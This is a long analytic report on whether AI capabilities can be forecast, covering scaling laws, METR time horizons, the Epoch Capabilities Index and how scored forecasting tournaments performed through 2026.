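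The curves worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, with far smaller squared errors than predictions based on compute. They also predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, though each of those tests included only one or two models. More impressively, the team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. One was Llama 3.1-405B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, the model that usually marked the boundary between "weaker" and "stronger" models.

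The method requires the stronger model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so somebody has to train and test that model first. A forecaster could instead estimate the three measures from planned compute. Within a family of similar models, the main measure rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but estimating the measures this way adds another source of error and assumes that the next model will resemble the last.

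In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the best models perform for a given amount of training compute. They used scores on six benchmarks from about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the models from one period, then tested it on models from the next, usually about three months later. The share of new models below the curve differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On four of the six benchmarks, the difference was within 2 points.

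These errors understate how far off a curve can be. The target is for 98% of models to fall below the curve, so an absurdly high curve with every model below it misses by only 2 points. On another measure, which also penalises a curve for being too high, the S-shaped curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's, a real but modest gain from knowing the compute. The main test also stayed within the range of compute that the team had already fitted, so it shows that the relationship lasted a few months but doesn't show whether it extends to larger models.

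The main exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, on which newer models tended to score above the curve. The team found the same pattern in a later check on models released up to March 2026. A forecaster who noticed that these errors ran mostly in one direction could have raised the curve, but would have had to guess by how much.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues looked for a better early predictor of performance than the loss. They gave a model worked solutions written by stronger AI models and measured how well it predicted each successive fragment. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step after reading the steps before it. The team used the first 80,000 training steps of a single 7-billion-parameter model to predict its scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4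 million, about 18 times further into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from the loss and 5.5 from compute.

The new signal was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. It did better on average largely because it avoided the errors of 10 points or more that the other two sometimes made. The benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and predicting how one training run will continue is easier than predicting how a bigger model will perform. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues used their measures to rank 18 existing models. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on general web text. They did not try the method on agents.

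None of these three studies is quite enough to refute the premise, because none forecast a particular model's scores before its training began. Judging the field by the tasks that scale reliably could also mislead, since Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as little as 39% of tasks do.

### What the laws leave out

Scaling laws for the loss describe *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much of what people now use AI for depends on later stages.

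Developers usually continue training with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Zhang and colleagues compared models fresh from pre-training with the best models after further training. The two groups scored similarly on an exam that mostly tests knowledge, but the first group was far behind on hard mathematics and on following instructions. For models with 13 billion parameters, the team's estimate of the best score rose between 2022 and 2026 from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on the knowledge exam. Some of these gains may have come from longer pre-training, since the comparison holds the number of parameters fixed but not the compute. Even so, a scaling law for the loss did not indicate in 2022 that small models would nearly master the mathematics problems but answer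 only about half of the knowledge questions correctly.

Developers can also spend more compute when the model is running. The simplest way is to let it try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a computer can recognise a correct answer, then the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. But the example shows why it may be impossible to say whether a model can do a task without specifying the budget.

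Tools make abilities even harder to predict. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the program that calls the model in a loop, connects it to tools such as a web browser and feeds back the results. The harness can matter as much as years of scaling. It accounts for the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which a formula with N and D could not have predicted.

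People discover some abilities only after a model is trained or released, having never thought to ask about them beforehand. Bowman notes that people seem to have discovered only after GPT-3's training that it could learn practical tasks from a handful of examples, and only several months after the public had access to it that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject.

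Once a technique exists, its benefits may be fairly predictable. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to forecast how well stronger ones would do on school mathematics problems, both when the models wrote out their reasoning and when they also took the most common of five answers. The forecasts were relatively accurate. But nobody can use this method to forecast the benefits of a technique that has not yet been invented.

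### How much of the premise survives

Forecasters can say a good deal about a model's general level and its scores on tasks similar to those they have already measured, so the premise that nobody can infer abilities from training is wrong as stated. It is true in a narrower sense, because before a model exists, nobody can reliably say when it will first manage a particular long or unfamiliar job, or what people will use the model for. Some of the errors have a steady direction, as in mathematics, and forecasters can partly correct for them. They can't correct for the spread caused by fluctuating wrong answers and by the random numbers that training starts from.

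That narrower premise supports the popular claim less than it may seem to. Someone who can't say which tasks the next model will master might still know roughly how many it will. If each of 200 tasks had an independent 50% chance of being mastered, the total would fall between 86 and 114 about 95% of the time. The chances are not independent, because one general measure accounts for most of the differences between models. The true range would therefore be wider, but forecasters can track that measure.

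These studies also looked ahead only a few months, one training run or one generation of models, using known methods. Over ten years, most of the uncertainty is in how much compute developers will have and what they will have learned to do with it, and a scaling law takes both as given. It also has no dates, because it plots results against compute. To get dates, forecasters plot progress against time, which lets them include the effect of new methods without knowing what those methods will be.

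## How far measured trends in AI progress can be extended

Forecasters who plot progress against time often use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a single benchmark rarely stays informative for more than a few years.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of 30.

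The estimate takes four steps.

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody produced a usable time, the researchers estimate one.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results, with two adjustable numbers, h and β, for each AI model:

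   chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

4. They read the time horizons off the curve. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β).

If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

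A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

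### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI's index uses no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind it, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

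The zero point is arbitrary, and the team set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-4 was rated 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not assume a steady rise over time.

The published index uses larger numbers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single overall score leaves out differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. By November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places on the index.

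### The trends and the 2024 speed-up

The 50% time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. But o3 was well above the line, which suggested that growth had sped up in 2024.

Later estimates pointed the same way. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set to 228 and found much shorter doubling times for recent years. In November 2026 METR published another update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Huxiu's figure of 12 hours for the same model presumably comes from different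 tasks.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, 228 tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

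The index shows a similar change. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year overall, but Ho and colleagues got a better fit with two lines that meet in April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as steep. However, when they ran their test for a speed-up on simulated data without one, it gave a false positive 38% of the time.

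To test whether the change could have been predicted, Ho and colleagues ran a *backtest*, in which a forecaster uses only the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what happened next. They fitted a line to the index up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had chosen the date to make the test hard, because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just afterwards. Every model that later set a record was a reasoning model.

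Extrapolating the earlier trend did not predict the speed-up, but the error was small over one year. A forecaster who had kept to the slope from before April 2024 would have been about 0.34 units too low after a year, a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. After ten years, the same error in the slope would make the forecast too low by more than three times the full distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

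Forecasters can detect a change of pace soon after it starts, but predicting how long the new pace will last is harder. In the team's simulations, the test usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months when all models sped up and the data were moderately noisy. The 2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending. The doubling time in the November update, equivalent to a tenfold increase each year, does not yet show a slowdown.

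### The arithmetic of ten years

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows over ten years by a factor of

2^(120/d)

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 17 times in a decade and grows about 145,000-fold. If it doubles every four months, it doubles 30 times and grows about a billion-fold. Two forecasters who disagree only about which of these rates is right will therefore differ by a factor of more than 7,000 after ten years.

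Even the uncertainty within a single fitted trend grows large over time. Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. Forecasts based on the two ends differ by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about 110 after ten. The interval also assumes that the true rate never changes.

Extrapolated task lengths soon stop meaning much. If the starting point is a 40-hour working week, a 145,000-fold increase gives tasks that would take one person about 2,900 years, and a billion-fold increase gives tasks that would take more than 20 million years. Nobody can time a person on such a task, and people divide very large projects among teams.

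As usual with fast growth, the choice of growth rate affects the date of a milestone much less than the horizon reached by a given date. Growing from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours is a 50-fold increase, which takes about 3.3 years at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster one. A trend can therefore be a reasonable guide to when the next milestone will arrive but nearly useless for describing AI in ten years.

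### Problems with the measurements

Whether the trends deserve even that much trust depends on what they measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The reanalysis instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

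Their curves predicted success on tasks held back from the fit better than METR's did, under 12 versions of proper scoring. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time, and rescaled the result, it matched METR's graph almost exactly. The graph may be a good record of ability even if some of its task lengths are misleading. The more serious problem for extrapolation is that longer tasks need not follow the same pattern. Beyond about a day, there could be another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one.

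The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people or none had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a four-month doubling time this would shift forecast dates by only about five months. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and the public data can't rule this out.

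In August, Costa (2026) asked in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* whether the public record could support dated forecasts at all. Costa checked 62 AI systems, chosen for their importance and available data, and found both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for only seven. Developers had kept the compute secret for most of the closed systems, and METR had no time horizons for the 35 open ones. METR produced 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%). These measurements are useful, but any flaw in METR's tasks could affect all of them at once.

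Costa also found that changing the tasks had stretched the scale. For seven systems measured on both the old set and the enlarged one, a tenfold difference in horizon on the old set corresponded to about a 16-fold difference on the new one. This would be enough to explain most of the drop in METR's doubling time for models since 2023, from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new. It can't explain all of the speed-up, because growth was also faster for recent models on the old tasks. The sample is small, and the true stretch could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Costa concludes that anyone who gives a date should state which version of which test it refers to, not that forecasting is impossible.

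### Saturation

Measures need new tasks because of *saturation*, which occurs when the best models score too similarly on a benchmark to be compared, as happened with MMLU. Amin (2026) found in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that the top five models on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another. Amin also cites a finding that about half of all active benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

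METR's tasks have had the same problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as "now nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had completion times measured on people. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that range spans more than a year of progress, so forecasters were extending a trend whose latest point was very uncertain.

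Small technical choices also matter more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting correction that shortened recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. Some forecasters leave out the newest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), for example, extends METR's trend lines to tasks that would take a person a working year but excludes every model with a horizon above 16 hours. Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models, so they don't account for error in the tasks.

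The index is less affected, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks while keeping the links to the old ones. But few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so its difficulty is hard to estimate from early results. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

A trend can also continue smoothly on a test while the test becomes a weaker guide to the work that people care about. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. The update included open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue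 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which used tasks from its own office. Neither of the two models at the top of the index met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, time horizons projected from the index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would follow the same trend a year and a half behind, at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that real work is on a slower trend. The evidence for OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, which is too short a period to show whether he is right. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues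 found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

### If compute grows more slowly

A line through time also hides the causes of progress, and one of them, the growth of compute, may weaken. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would follow. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates. Under these assumptions, that is possible only if one growth rate is proportional to the other:

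future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the doubling time of the horizon becomes twice as long.

The team applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining growth would fall in the slow period.

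Part of this forecast is already out of date. A one-month horizon is only about two doublings beyond a one-week horizon, so at the late-2026 pace, models would reach it around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The argument still matters for later milestones. If the doubling time were four months for five years and eight months for the next five, the horizon would grow about 6 million-fold over the decade, rather than a billion-fold.

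The evidence for the formula is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They also assume that compute, not research labour, limits the improvement of algorithms, which excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

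### Agreement between imperfect measures

Defenders of extrapolation can reply that several flawed measures show similar trends. The index doesn't use METR's human times, yet it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Its overall rate of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four or five months. Progress on both measures also sped up by similar factors in 2024, 1.95 for the index and about 1.75 for the time horizon, if the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four. METR reports exponential trends in other fields too, though the horizons there start from very different levels.

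The agreement among these measures is good evidence that the rapid progress isn't specific to one set of tasks. But the evidence is weaker than the number of measures suggests, because they all track the same few companies' models and mostly use problems that a computer can check, which are the kind developers train their models on. If progress on judgement were slower, the measures could all agree and still overstate it.

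### How far ahead extrapolation has worked

The index passed its one backtest with a small error at a lead time of one year. The time horizon allows a rough test over about a year and a half, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6 Astra. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, the long-run doubling time of seven months projects a horizon of about 11 hours, and a faster doubling time of four months projects about 41. The reported figure was about a working week, or 40 hours. The long-run projection was too low by a factor of nearly four and would have reached 40 hours about a year late. The faster projection, for which there was already some evidence in early 2025, was almost exactly right, though the close match is partly luck because METR changed its tasks in between.

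The long-run trend has also given forecasts that were too low over shorter periods. Cotra noted that in early 2026 it pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, half of what METR found in November. These misses all come from a single speed-up, even though they look like a correctable bias. One change of pace in seven years is too little to show how often such changes happen or how large they tend to be, and the spread of ten-year forecasts depends on both.

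The premise that trends in AI progress do not hold for ten years is therefore untested. Extrapolating trends has been useful one to two years ahead, with forecasts off by a factor of a few in level and by about a year in timing. A ten-year extrapolation assumes that developers will keep finding the compute and new methods to sustain the pace, and that somebody will be able to build tests long enough to measure it. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that models would be able to do one-month tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If models keep up the pace of late 2026, they will reach that point a year or more earlier.

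## How scored forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

The evidence on whether forecasters have done badly with AI comes from people who made numerical forecasts under rules for settling the questions. The record of extended trend lines can't show this, because extending a line takes little judgement. Organisers have run contests with scored forecasts since 2019, and most of the questions settled so far concerned outcomes no more than about three years away.

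### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems without multiple-choice options.

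| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that hard to believe.

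Unlucky timing made the MATH miss look worse. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and Google published it on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, how accurate a forecast for a single date looks can depend on when a company publishes its results.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that forecasts were better in the second year. In July 2022 he had registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two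 existing models should already give about 74%. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain some of the overconfidence. Steinhardt became more optimistic that experts can forecast well when they make formal predictions with some reward for accuracy, though he had results from only two benchmarks.

A broader tournament on Metaculus began in 2019, with 111 questions about AI and lead times from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had settled by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* and found no overall bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. When it overestimated, it usually did so by a lot. Outcomes fell in the lowest tenth of the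 crowd's distribution more often than between the 10th percentile and the median, a range that should contain four times as many.

Metaculus reports a version of the log score in which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. The crowd therefore did better on AI than an even spread would have, but much worse than it did on numerical questions overall. Prieto could not tell whether it knew less about AI or put in less effort. He found no loss of accuracy at longer lead times, but he mostly compared lead times of under a year with lead times of about two years.

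### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages, with rewards both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had been resolved by mid-2025.

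Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests: MATH, MMLU, the reading-comprehension test QuALITY, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
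|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are presumably the probabilities of a result at least as good as the actual one. For a calibrated forecaster, such figures would average 50% over many questions. The four questions were not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all of them. If they had been independent, a calibrated forecaster would have had about one chance in 600 of getting four figures as low as the superforecasters'. At the other extreme, if a single surprise caused all four results, the superforecasters gave roughly a 10% chance to one event that then happened, as good forecasters quite often do.

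On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes that year, respectively, which was 32 and 60 times the actual 0.01 million. Caution about new technology alone therefore does not explain why both groups underestimated AI progress.

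Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants failed to beat two baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The group's median forecast was considerably better than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the "no change" baseline and no evidence that it beat the trend baseline. The baselines had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't occur, though "no change" would have been a bad forecast on the AI benchmarks.

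The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks deserve more trust, so they compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. At least so far, accuracy over three years does not help in judging whose risk estimates for 2100 are more reliable.

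### The AI Digest survey of 2025

In late 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey asking people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. They were an unusual group, as half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

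| Benchmark | Best score at first | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40, which gives a skill score of about 0.75 based on average misses. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. If the no-change baseline includes those scores, the skill score is still 0.67.

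The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, where some respondents had reasoned that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because they would look dangerous. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were about as accurate.

The survey also covered OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models in four categories. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI abolished the fourth category, persuasion. The average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill.

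The weapons question shows how a resolution rule can mislead forecasters. A model qualified for the high rating if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to a beginner. Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that models would not invent new threats, but they also wrongly doubted that models could do much for beginners.

The respondents' forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology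 as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. That forecast was too high, and proportionally further off than the revenue forecast, which was too low.

Cotra came third of the 421. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast was much too low. She noted that people are usually believed to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating usefulness.

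### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers.

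For a numerical question, each person gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The organisers publish the resolution rule and background figures with the question, and pay prizes under a proper scoring rule. They also correct for who agreed to take part. Employees of leading laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who replied, and giving the employees' answers more weight made little difference to the results.

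In the first survey, in mid-2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of experts thought the score would reach 90% by then. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so it passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 within little more than a year of the survey.

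The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, went out of date even faster. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on its hard problems for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

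This miss is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the Institute's article pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. With so few problems, that score is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

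The final error on that question will depend on which tasks count. The working week in METR's November update implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, assuming the usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. That is two or three times the experts' forecast. The forecast would be too high if Huxiu's figure of 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra were used.

### Two forecasters score themselves

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This last comparison deserves less weight than the others because leaders seldom specify how to judge whether their predictions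 came true.

Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32%, a score that models had already passed by the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated going from 2% to 4% on a hard test as similar to going from 10% to 12%, when at a steady rate of progress it takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

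In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task given 80% | Status in August | Task given 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
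| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | On track | A short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A first-rate ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

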